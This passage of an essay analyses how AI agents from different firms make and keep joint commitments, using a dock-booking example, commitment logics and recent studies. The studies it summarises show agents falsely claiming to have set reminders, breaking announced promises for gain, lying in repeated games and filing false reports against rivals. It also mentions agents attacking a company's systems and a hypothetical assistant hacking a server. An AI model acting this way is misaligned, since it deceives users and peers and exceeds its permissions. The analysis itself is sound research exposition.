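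One view is that the retailer's agent owes the other agents nothing. It only spoke for the retailer, and the retailer has now changed its instructions. The other firms can complain to the retailer, which is able to compensate them. This view also prevents agents from siding with each other against the people they work for. If the retailer's agent had to keep its commitments to the other agents whatever the retailer said, the carrier's agent could talk it into a bad bargain and then hold it to the result. But the other firms would discover the change only when their trucks had nowhere to unload, and by then an apology from the retailer might not help much.

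The agent could instead owe them notice. It would follow the order, but only after posting in the channel that it would stop keeping to the limit, so that the carrier could send its truck elsewhere. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar found that people expect something like this even in casual joint action, and it seems the least anyone should expect after an explicit agreement. Honesty also supports giving notice, because the agent's "agreed" is still in the channel, and if it says nothing, the others will go on relying on a statement it knows is out of date. A manager who wanted the advantage of surprise might order the agent to keep quiet. It would then have to decline to hold the slots secretly, although it needn't stop the manager from booking them himself.

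On the most demanding view, the agent must keep to the ten minutes even against its principal's orders, unless the law, someone's safety or an exception the parties accepted in advance requires otherwise. Some human professionals have similar duties. An English solicitor may formally undertake to the other side's lawyers that she will pay off her client's mortgage from the proceeds of a sale. She must then do so even if the client later objects. Others can rely on her word because she was free not to give it and could lose her right to practise if she broke it.

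A booking agent has no professional licence to lose. It would also have to judge when an exception applies, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* says current agents severely lack the capacity for moral decisions. A wrong refusal could leave a shipment of medicine outside. These problems are smaller if the retailer decides beforehand, for example by instructing its agent to keep to any accepted limit until the retailer formally withdraws from the agreement. When the agent refuses the Friday order, it is then following its principal's decision rather than putting its peers first.

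Without such an instruction, giving notice looks like the best default for agents today. It limits the damage to the carrier and the warehouse and leaves the retailer in control of its own agent. But it doesn't release the retailer from its obligation. On Gilbert's account, the carrier and the warehouse could still demand the slots.

### Duties to outsiders

Neither peers nor principals can release an agent from its duties to anyone else. If all three agents agreed to let trucks wait in the fire lane, everyone in the building would still have the same complaint, even if Gilbert is right that parties to an immoral agreement have standing against each other. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that a large group of agents had worked together to attack another company's systems, although these agents all came from one developer.

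A principal's permission has similar limits. In March 2026 an American court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent had acted with its users' permission. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction* reports that the court held this permission did not override Amazon's express prohibition. Likewise, the carrier can't authorise its agent to use the warehouse's software if the warehouse has forbidden it. The Business Times describes a more extreme example from a Singapore discussion paper of May 2026. A personal assistant has to sign its user up for a class at midnight but finds that the server holding her data is down. It hacks the server and leaks other people's information, which her wish to attend the class gave it no right to do.

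Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two US senators announced on 1 October 2026. It would expose both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. Meanwhile, one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can determine which of the two firms ultimately bears the cost, but they can't take away the claim of someone whose data leaked, because that person never accepted them.

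## Commitments as public records, and how well agents keep them

If the carrier owes the retailer something under the ten-minute rule, the dock needs a way to state what the carrier owes, to whom, and what would settle the obligation. Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models, because they wanted separate programs to work in teams. Some defined a team's commitments by what its members believe and want, while others treated a commitment as a public relation between two parties that anyone with the message log can check.

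### Teams defined by what their members believe

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in *Teamwork* (1991), asked how a convoy differs from cars that happen to take the same road. Their answer is that the drivers in a convoy have a *joint persistent goal*. Slightly simplified, a team has such a goal to achieve $p$, for a reason $q$, when:

1. The members mutually believe that $p$ is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that they all want $p$ to become true.
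3. Each keeps a weaker goal concerning $p$, and they mutually believe this, until they mutually believe that $p$ is achieved, that it is impossible, or that $q$ no longer holds.

Under the weaker goal, a member pursues $p$ as long as they think it is still possible and worth achieving. If they privately discover that $p$ is achieved, impossible or pointless, their goal is to make this mutually believed. So a driver whose engine fails has to let the rest of the convoy know rather than just drop out.

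Suppose the three dock agents have the joint goal of keeping every hold under ten minutes today, and the carrier's agent finds that the release button no longer works. It may give up the goal, but it must tell the others. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar found that people seem to expect similar notice even in casual joint action. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, however, no agent owes another this notice, because giving it is part of what having the goal means. If the carrier's agent gives up and stays silent, the theory implies only that the three never had a joint persistent goal, not that the carrier's agent wronged the others.

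When messages can get lost, mutual belief is as hard to reach as common knowledge, unless the agents assume that every message arrives.

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus paid more attention to how a team works out the details of its plan. In their *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996), the members of a team with a *SharedPlan* either mutually believe in a way of doing the task or are still working one out. Each intends to do its own part and intends *that* the others succeed in theirs. Intending that something happen doesn't commit an agent to any particular act, but it rules out getting in the way and gives the agent a reason to help. A warehouse agent with such an intention would not, for instance, delay every confirmation by fifteen minutes. As in Bratman's theory, ordinary intentions explain the cooperation without any appeal to obligations.

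Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) drew on both theories to program teams of simulated helicopter pilots. The same programmers could write every pilot's beliefs and goals, which nobody can do for agents from three different companies.

### Why agents from different makers need something public

Munindar Singh's *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) criticized the standard languages of the time for defining messages by the sender's state of mind. For example, an agent could properly "inform" another of something only if it believed it. His main objection was that nobody can tell whether an agent is following such a standard, because outsiders can't tell whether another company's program believes what it sends, and programs built in different ways may not have beliefs in the same sense. The standard therefore can't settle a dispute between firms. A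 commitment is easier to check because it starts with a message others can read and ends with an event they can observe.

The objection applies at least as strongly to language models, since even their developers struggle to read beliefs from their internal states. An outside tester who certified that an agent means what it writes would be relying on evidence about how the agent tends to behave. If the retailer wants to know whether the carrier's agent broke the rule at two o'clock on Tuesday, the booking log is much better evidence.

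Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, accepts that commitments have a lot to do with agents' minds, but holds that events in the world, which others can check, determine whether an agent has kept one. The parties can make a belief part of what they agree on. In his example, a commitment to make the sky green differs from a commitment to make it appear green to the creditor.

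In *Commitments: From Individual Intentions to Groups and Organizations* (1995), Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished an agent's commitment to its own plans from a *social commitment*, which one agent (the debtor) has to another (the creditor). It entitles the creditor to check on the debtor, to demand the promised action and to complain if it doesn't happen. The commitment exists even if the debtor never intended to keep it. The creditor's entitlements come close to what Gilbert calls standing, though Castelfranchi was describing how organisations hold together.

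Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti used social commitments to define what messages do. In *A Commitment-Based Approach to Agent Communication* (2004), a request creates a provisional commitment for the agent that receives it, and the commitment takes effect if that agent accepts. One agent can't directly commit another, much as in Burgess's Promise Theory.

### The dock rule in Singh's notation

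Singh writes a commitment as $C(x, y, G, p)$. Within the group $G$, the debtor $x$ is responsible to the creditor $y$ for ensuring that the condition $p$ comes about. The group, called the *context*, supplies the applicable norms and resolves disputes between debtor and creditor. Let $p_c$ be the condition that the carrier's agent holds no slot for more than ten minutes without confirming it. The carrier's commitment to the retailer is then $C(c, r, G, p_c)$.

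Singh describes six operations on commitments:

| Operation | Who performs it | Example at the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Usually the debtor, by a message or by taking on a role | The carrier's agent replies that it agrees |
| Discharge | The debtor, by making the condition true | It releases an unconfirmed slot at minute nine |
| Cancel | The debtor, if the group's policy allows it | It posts that it will no longer keep to the limit |
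| Release | The creditor or the group | The retailer's agent lets it keep a slot for longer |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Another of the carrier's agents takes over its holds |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | The retailer passes its claim to a firm that now uses its slots |

A commitment can end unfulfilled if the debtor cancels it or the other side releases the debtor. A policy determines when the debtor may cancel, which could be at any time, never, or only after cancelling some other commitment. Suppose the policy at the dock let each agent cancel only after the other two had done so. Nobody could cancel first, so the rule would last until the group released everyone. This is close to Gilbert's claim that no party can rescind a joint commitment alone, but here the restriction comes from a software setting.

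There are two ways to write the whole agreement. One gives each agent a separate commitment to each of the others, matching the six duties on Hohfeld's analysis, so each creditor can grant its own exceptions. The other way makes the group itself the creditor:

$$C(c, G, G, p_c), \qquad C(r, G, G, p_r), \qquad C(w, G, G, p_w).$$

Now only the group can grant an exception. Singh uses this form, with cancellation ruled out, to define what a member of a group *ought* to do. It is also closer to Gilbert's account, which gives the warehouse a say in whether the carrier may overrun. The three messages in the channel don't show which version the agents adopted, so the record's designer has to decide.

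The context group has a lot of power. If the company that runs the booking software counts as the context, it could release the carrier even if the retailer objects. Delegation carries a similar risk because Singh's list of who may delegate leaves out the creditor, as does Milosevic and Rabhi's formula. Under Singh's approach, however, the group can adopt a policy that requires the creditor's consent.

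Later versions add a condition that triggers the commitment. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose that agents built on language models use $C(x, y, r, u)$ for "$x$ is committed to $y$ that if $r$ holds, $u$ will come about". (Here $r$ is a condition, not the retailer.) A testing agent might be committed to a coding agent to have results available once the code arrives. If the results don't come, a second commitment takes effect, such as one to pass the work to a human reviewer. A language model would translate ordinary remarks into the notation, such as a team leader's "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours." Dam and colleagues haven't yet tested this part of their proposal.

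Other designs specify how the record is created. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* starts the record as a request whose terms the two agents can still negotiate, then tracks acceptance, progress reports and evidence of completion. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) places a checking program between each agent and the channel. The programmer decides privately how the agent chooses, and the checking program sends only messages that fit the agreed protocol and the agent's earlier messages. In one example, a buyer tries to accept and reject the same quote, and the program sends neither message. A similar check could stop two copies of the carrier's agent from promising one slot to two firms, if the copies shared a message history. But it only filters messages, so it couldn't make a silent agent give up a slot.

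### When every pair is committed but the group is not

Singh's six separate commitments may not amount to a single commitment by all three agents. In *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*, Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026) present a logic that distinguishes the two. It uses *simplicial complexes*, which are shapes made of points, lines, filled triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. A point represents one agent's commitment, a line represents a joint commitment of two agents, and a filled triangle represents a joint commitment of three.

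Their example is a party that Alex wants to hold with Baldo and Carla. If all three say in a group chat that they are coming, the model is a filled triangle. If each pair instead talks separately, and each person tells the other that they will come, the model is an empty triangle of three lines, because every pair is committed but the group is not.

In the logic, $\mathbf{D}_H\varphi$ means "the members of $H$ are jointly committed to $\varphi$". It is true at a piece $X$ of the shape if $X$ includes a point for every member of $H$, and $\varphi$ is true at every piece that shares those points with $X$. Let $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$ now mean that Alex, Baldo and Carla come to the party. On the line between Alex and Baldo, $\mathbf{D}_{\{a,b\}}(p_a \wedge p_b)$ is true, and the matching formulas are true on the other two lines. But $\mathbf{D}_{\{a,b,c\}}(p_a \wedge p_b \wedge p_c)$ is false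 everywhere in the empty triangle, because no piece contains all three people. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana prove in general that all the agents in a model can be jointly committed exactly when some piece has a point for each of them.

The result agrees with Gilbert's requirement that all the parties express their readiness openly to one another. Suppose the three dock agents had agreed to the ten-minute limit in private pairs. Each agent's log would contain two acceptances, and each agent might well conclude that all three had adopted a rule. But the retailer's agent and the carrier's agent could drop the limit between themselves without asking the warehouse's agent.

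The logic also distinguishes refusing from not answering. If Carla says she isn't coming, she is committed to staying away, since she can't expect the others to keep room for her. If she never replies, she isn't committed either way.

A filled triangle always includes its three sides, so in this logic a joint commitment among three agents includes one between each pair. If the carrier dropped out, the retailer and the warehouse would still have a joint commitment. That seems wrong if each accepted the limit only on condition that all three did. The logic can represent such conditions, but whoever builds the model has to add them. In a version of the example where Baldo and Carla will each come only if the other does, the model has one triangle in which both come and another in which neither does.

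A more serious difficulty is that the logic accepts the axiom

$$\mathbf{D}_H\varphi \rightarrow \varphi,$$

which means that whatever a group is jointly committed to is true. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana justify this by assuming that agents are faithful to their commitments, and they leave unfaithful agents to future work. But the carrier's twenty-five-minute hold is interesting only because the agent had accepted the limit and then overran. The logic can't describe both facts at once. Its second part lets agents replace their commitments, but any that they don't restate disappear, so the overrun still doesn't count as a breach. Gilbert would add that a party can't end a joint commitment by failing to mention it. For now, the logic is better at working out who is committed with whom than at identifying who has let whom down.

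### Does a record create the obligation?

Suppose the booking software stores a row with the carrier as debtor, the retailer as creditor, "release after ten minutes" as the condition and "open" as the status. A bug might have added the row when nobody had agreed to anything, or the retailer's agent might have excused the carrier while the software was offline. In either case we would call the record mistaken, so what the carrier owes can't simply be whatever the record contains.

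Some records bring about what they record. In England, a buyer of registered land becomes its legal owner only when the Land Registry enters the transfer. The firms at the dock could agree that a limit binds them only once it appears in the software. But just as the register's legal effect comes from a statute, the effect of the dock's record would come from the firms' agreement, so the record can't be what makes that agreement binding.

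Singh's notation also doesn't explain why a commitment binds. One could enter a parking meter as the debtor, and all six operations would still be well defined. A defender of the public approach might reply that this asks too much, because being obligated may just mean having a place in a practice that others recognise, as being a goalkeeper means having a place in a game. This reply is plausible where the firms use the record, by demanding what it lists and accepting excuses only from those it names. But then the firms' practice makes the entry true, and the same entry in a database that nobody consulted would not bind anyone.

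The record is best seen as a useful description. If it is accurate, people who disagree about whether software can owe anything can still agree from it that a hold overran and that nobody had excused it. But an agent that keeps its own record may get it wrong.

### Who may release an agent from a promise?

Two studies from October 2026 tested how language models handle their promises. The studies share seven of their nine authors. In both, the agent makes its promises to people, so neither tests a joint commitment between agents, but both test abilities that a party to a joint commitment would need.

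*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) places an AI assistant in a company chat channel that many employees use. Alice asks it to book a room called Maple for Friday once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Somebody then cancels the request, and later a message announces that the agenda is final. Only Alice, someone she has named to decide, or someone authorised by company policy has the standing to release the assistant from its promise. Rank alone doesn't confer that standing, so Alice's manager may lack it even if a junior colleague has it.

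Wei and colleagues varied who cancels and how, whether the system prompt contains a policy about cancellation, how long the assistant has to remember its promise, and what it promised to do. This produced 1,440 episodes, of which they used 360 to adjust the prompts. They reported results for six models on the other 1,080. An assistant can make two opposite errors. In an *unauthorised release*, it drops the promise because someone without standing told it to. In an *override*, it does what it promised although someone with standing has released it.

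Smaller models were more likely to override a cancellation. When Alice herself cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69% of runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then made the booking when it saw that the agenda was final. Larger models tracked cancellations well but accepted them from people without standing to cancel. With no policy in the prompt, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after such a colleague told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Almost every model also obeyed a colleague who wrote, after Alice had cancelled, that the booking should go ahead. The rates were 67% to 100%, except for gpt-6.1-sol at 8%.

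Agents forgot some of the promises they dropped. Llama-3.1-8B failed to act in 64% of runs in which nobody had cancelled anything, so its high rate of unauthorised release is weak evidence of whom it obeys. The sender's rank had some influence when a message was ambiguous. gpt-6.1-sol checked with Alice in 89% of runs when a colleague reported that she no longer needed the room, but never when her manager reported the same thing.

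The larger models did much better when given a one-paragraph policy stating that only the requester or someone they name may cancel, and that the assistant should check other cancellations with the requester. The share of episodes that gpt-6.1-sol handled fully correctly rose from 50% to 81%. The policy did much less to stop models from carrying out promises after a valid release, and for gpt-6-luna the rate of this error rose from 21% to 49%.

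Wei and colleagues then gave the models information from a perfectly accurate record. A note naming the person to whom the assistant owed the promise reduced unauthorised release. But it increased override in three of the four models where override was a substantial problem, because the note still listed the promise to Alice as open after she had cancelled. In Gemma-4-12B, override rose from 53% to 74% with this note, but fell to 32% when the note also showed whether someone with standing had released the promise.

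A real assistant has no perfect record of its promises, so in the last experiment the models kept their own ledger, with instructions to record every promise and every change to a promise. The table gives the results in percent. "Released promises kept" is the rate of override without the policy, and "false releases" is how often the ledger recorded a release by someone without the standing to grant it.

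| Model | Released promises kept: no ledger | Released promises kept: ledger | False releases: ledger only | False releases: ledger and policy | Fully correct: policy only | Fully correct: ledger and policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 6 | 67 | 46 | 44 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 0 | 77 | 1 | 63 | 73 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 4 | 84 | 14 | 59 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 24 | 85 | 68 | 35 | 40 |
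| gpt-6-luna | 21 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 49 | 83 |

Without the policy, the ledger reduced one error but increased the other. The models acted on what they had written down, but they often wrote down a release from whoever had spoken last. Every model scored higher with both the ledger and the policy than with the policy alone, though only gpt-6-luna's improvement is clearly larger than chance could explain.

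These experiments come close to testing whether an agent is committed *to* someone, because they vary whose consent it has. With no policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped its promise 59 percentage points more often when the speaker had standing than when the speaker lacked it, and Llama did so 5 points more often. With the policy, the differences were 83 and 10 points. So the best model distinguished the creditor from others to some extent on its own, and much better when its operator told it to. A sceptic could say that with the policy it was following its operator and had no commitment to Alice. The experimenters wrote the assistant's promise into the conversation, so the models never decided whether to make it.

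The release rule that Wei and colleagues use for scoring would not suit every agreement. An agent with a perfect score would let the carrier overrun as soon as the retailer's agent allowed it, even though Gilbert's account also requires the warehouse's consent. A ledger for a joint commitment would need to record all the parties whose consent is required, and nobody has yet tested whether models can apply a rule that requires consent from all of them.

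### Promises that an agent cannot keep

Many agents run only when a message arrives. If the carrier's agent works like this, it can place a hold and promise to release it after ten minutes, but it will then do nothing until someone messages it. It would have no way to keep that promise on its own, even if it handled every cancellation correctly.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call an agent's promise to do something after its current turn *empty* if nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry it out. They gave models 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", in five setups. In one, the model had no tools, and in another it had only basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling, memory between conversations, or passing work to a human team.

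Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4% and usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. The comparison is rough because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the responses, including its own, and ran at different settings.

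The 45.9% may also be too high. Human annotators who checked a sample disagreed with some of the failures the automated judge had found. Tang and colleagues calculate that the true rate is at least 31.5%. Over half of the requests came from hand-written templates, which produced more failures than requests taken from real voice commands.

Giving the models a scheduler reduced failures to 14.8%, but they didn't call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, leaving aside replies that mainly asked for missing details. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. They told the model what its software could do between messages, gave it a "capability card" with firm instructions never to promise what it hadn't scheduled, or had it rewrite any reply that the automated checker flagged. The table shows the changes in percentage points. *Over-refusal* means declining a request that the model could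 have carried out.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it only made the replies honest and did not make the promised actions happen. A user who wanted a reminder would learn that there wasn't one. At the dock, an honest reply would at least warn the retailer not to rely on the carrier's agent. It would be better for the carrier's agent to set a timer whenever it placed a hold. The retailer's agent could then ask for evidence of the timer before accepting the promise.

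Whether a promise the agent can't keep creates an obligation depends on the theory. Tang and colleagues follow Searle in requiring that a proper promise be one the agent is able to keep, so this promise is defective from the start. But a person who promises what he can't do still seems to owe something to whoever relied on him, if only a prompt warning. In Singh's notation, the commitment exists and goes unfulfilled, whatever the reason.

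### Promises that it pays to break

An agent may gain by breaking a promise it could have kept. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models in six simple games. In one, diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish costs \$8 and gives \$10 worth of enjoyment, while a cheap one costs \$2 and gives \$5 worth. If one of five diners announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, that diner gets \$5 more enjoyment and pays \$1.20 more, a gain of \$3.80. The other four also pay \$1.20 more each, so the table as a whole is \$1 worse off.

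The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of all scenarios. Qwen3-30B did so least, in 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash most, in 68.2%. On average, models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, compared with 38.4% when their gain made the group worse off. Another model assessed the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the nine models, it judged that the reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise in the majority of cases.

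This is weaker evidence of untrustworthiness than the headline figure suggests. Shi and colleagues assigned each model its announcement instead of letting it choose. They told the model to maximise its own payoff, set no penalty for changing its mind and tested every possible combination of announcements, including foolish ones. For example, if everyone has announced that they will volunteer for a job that needs only one person, one of them can stay at home without letting anyone down. The prompt also asked for only brief reasoning, so a model that didn't mention its promise may still have taken it into account. No other agents were present, and each model responded to a list of what others had supposedly announced.

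A second experiment avoids some of these problems. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier models play repeated games in groups, some made up of copies of one model and others mixed. In each of ten rounds, an agent stated its intention privately, made a public announcement, and then acted. Most agents that broke their word had already planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the departures from an announcement were already in the agent's private plan. Honesty also varied between games, and the same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another.

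The mixed groups are the closest experiment so far to agents from different developers making promises to each other. Some models treated an announcement as binding, and others treated it as *cheap talk*, a message that neither affects payoffs directly nor binds the sender. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, so repeated play didn't correct the mismatch. Gilbert's story of the manufactured creatures suggests that something similar would happen if Bram and Greta carried a table together, though announcing one's own next move falls far short of adopting a rule with other agents. Before the dock agents rely on one another's "I agree", their principals would do well to test them together, because testing each agent with copies of itself wouldn't reveal that they understand the words differently.

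## Norms that work without joint commitment

If some agents treat "I agree" as binding and others don't, the firms at the dock could stop relying on their agents' agreement. Each firm mainly needs unconfirmed holds to end after ten minutes. On this rival view, a shared deployment needs reliable compliance, and its operators don't need to know whether the agents owe it to each other.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that training can't guarantee how an agent will behave among other agents, so designers should change the agents' environment until complying is each agent's best option. Their main tool is a *governance graph*, a formal description of who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how the system records and reviews evidence. This approach doesn't depend on whether an agent accepted a rule or what it meant by accepting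 it.

### Conventions that nobody agreed to

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explains how people can settle on a rule without making an agreement. When a phone line cuts out, both people want exactly one of them to call back. If the original caller usually does so in their town, everyone expects it and carries on doing it. Slightly simplified, Lewis counts a regularity as a convention for a recurring situation when the following are true and common knowledge in the population:

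1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. Everyone prefers to conform if the others do, because they need to coordinate and this is one of at least two regularities that would let them.

The scheduling agents that kept replying at the same moment could have used a convention about who writes first. The ten-minute limit fits the definition of a convention less well, because the carrier might prefer to overrun when the others keep to the limit. The limit could become a convention if the firms deal with each other repeatedly and one agent's overruns would lead the others to overrun too.

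In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether groups of language models form conventions by themselves. Each group had 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, a program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents' scores rose if their letters matched and fell if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

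At first, several letters were about equally popular, but then one spread until every agent used it. This happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, and all but the oldest Llama had a shared letter by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus.

The groups favoured some letters even when single agents didn't. In one set of tests with two letters, M and Q, agents without any history chose both about equally. After a match, they repeated their letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch they switched 97.3% of the time. But their later choices favoured M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.848, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q with probability only 0.451. Such small differences add up as the agents keep meeting.

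Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other letter. Enough of them could make the whole group switch, though it took more to overturn a letter the group favoured. A firm with many agents at a dock could perhaps change everyone's habits in the same way, without persuading anyone that the new habit was better.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerged from the interactions. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game in which one should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that the group would converge. So the models may have been reproducing what their training data contained about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to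 data leakage"* (2025) points out that an agent still has to adapt to its partners' choices, and that a bias that appears only in the group is hard to trace to the training data.

The source of the skill matters little to a dock manager. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention evidence that economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than other people, and those students do coordinate. A more serious limitation is that each group ran on a single model, so the study never mixed agents from different developers. The favoured letters differed between models.

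The random pairing may also have helped. Two agents that play only each other, and switch 97.3% of the time after a mismatch, can get stuck. If one plays M and the other Q, there is about a 95% chance ($0.973^2$) that both switch and mismatch again. An agent that meets many partners is less likely to get stuck like this, but a dock with three agents is closer to the fixed pair.

A convention binds agents in two of the four senses, because they are disposed to comply and each has a reason to comply as long as the others do. If one of Ashery and colleagues' agents picked the wrong letter, its partner lost points, but nothing in the setup entitled the partner to the right letter. Lewis thought that people who break a convention can expect criticism, because they frustrate what others want and reasonably expect. Gilbert, who explains social rules in terms of joint commitment, would answer that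 frustrating someone's expectations doesn't by itself give that person the standing to demand anything.

### A platform's rules and the newcomer

The company that runs the booking software could impose the limit itself. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes this kind of arrangement for buildings, where agents from different suppliers may control heating, energy use and access. He would give them a *constitution*, a set of rules that binds every admitted agent, whoever built it. The constitution also sets out how people may change the lesser rules, and is harder to change than those rules.

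Ghoroghi distinguishes *regimentation*, which makes breaking a rule impossible, from *enforcement*, which detects and penalises breaches. At the dock, software that cancels every unconfirmed hold at minute ten would be regimentation. It would work even on an agent that had never read the rule or interpreted it differently from the others, so it avoids much of the difficulty that independent training causes. In Ghoroghi's design, a continuously updated simulation of the building checks each command before it reaches the equipment. He accepts that the simulation can be wrong, so somebody has to audit it and hear appeals.

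Suppose a brewery's agent starts booking slots in November, months after the other three agents adopted their limit in the channel. If the platform has since added the limit to its terms and the brewery accepted them, the brewery owes it at least to the platform to follow the limit. It is less clear whether the brewery also owes this to the retailer, but people can bind themselves to each other through an organiser. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), the House of Lords held that yacht owners who had each accepted a club's racing rules had a contract with one another.

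If the limit exists only in the old messages, the brewery's agent has not agreed to it. On Gilbert's account, to join the commitment the agent would have to express readiness to uphold the limit with the others. Starting to book could express this, as sitting down at a card table expresses readiness to play by the table's rules, but only if the agent knew about the limit and everyone understood booking in that way. The other three must also be ready to include the newcomer. They could arrange this in advance by adopting the limit "with anyone who books here" and showing each new agent the message before its first booking.

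David Hume objected to a similar argument, that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. If this is the only dock within a hundred kilometres, the brewery's booking is weak evidence that it accepts the limit. Gilbert thinks people can make binding agreements under pressure, so on her account the lack of alternatives would not prevent a joint commitment, but it would make it harder to tell whether the brewery's agent had expressed readiness to commit or was just using the only dock available.

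Stahl (2024), in *Social Norms and Obligation*, thinks Gilbert's requirement makes joint commitment look too much like a contract. Strangers at a bus stop share a norm of queuing, but it would be odd to say that they first became ready to commit themselves to it and then did so. On his alternative, a group is jointly committed to a norm if and only if every member:

- believes that people ought to follow it, perhaps only on condition that the others believe this too;
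- robustly intends it to serve as a standard;
- accepts that other members, speaking for the group, may criticise them for breaking it, and that they may do the same to others.

People can acquire these attitudes by growing up in a community, without announcing anything. The brewery's agent might acquire something like them from its instructions and a few weeks at the dock. To test the third condition, one could send the agent the same complaint from a member and from an outsider, and check whether it treats only the member as entitled to complain. But Stahl's account implies that an agent without these attitudes isn't jointly committed, so a brewery could keep its agent out of the joint commitment by instructing it to ignore criticism. The platform's cancellation of holds would still apply to that agent.

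### Penalties and the agents that exploit them

Software can't prevent every kind of misconduct, such as misleading advertising, so a platform may have to penalise it instead. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when agents can report one another. They built three simulated environments:

- **Marketing:** agents post about products on social media and compete for users' votes. The rules forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
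- **Chatbots:** two agents answer the same request and users vote for the better answer. The rules forbid harmful content and violations of privacy.
- **Fishery:** agents take fish from a shared lake, where overfishing reduces the stock for everyone. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reports.

Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad. Some bad agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. Others had prompts telling them to do anything from winning at all costs to using reports as a weapon. All the agents knew the rules, and each simulation lasted 15 rounds.

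At first, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to, so the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same agents mostly filed accurate reports, presumably because they gained when the platform removed agents that overfished. But agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports there that most agents were gone within three rounds.

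Having a small language model check each report helped, but a liar whose report failed could try again the next round. Removing anyone who filed a false report stopped this, at the price of also removing good agents that had made an honest mistake. Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave each agent a *reliability* score. If $v$ is the number of an agent's reports that the checker upheld and $f$ the number it rejected, the simplest version is

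$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + f}.$$

A new agent starts with a reliability of two thirds. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reliability to the accused agent's suspicion score, and checks the accusation once that score reaches two thirds. So the platform checks a single report from a new agent at once, but waits for several reports when they come from agents with a poor record.

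An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. The remedy is to count false reports more heavily, and to make each one cost more than the last:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}.$$

The following table gives the reliability of an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports, with $k = 3$. In the middle column, each false report counts three times, without escalation.

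| True and false reports | Equal weight | Triple weight | Triple weight, escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 of each | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 20 of each | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Without escalation, the agent's reliability levels off at a half or a quarter, however often the agent lies, but with escalation it keeps falling. After five reports of each kind, triggering a check would take six reports from equally unreliable agents.

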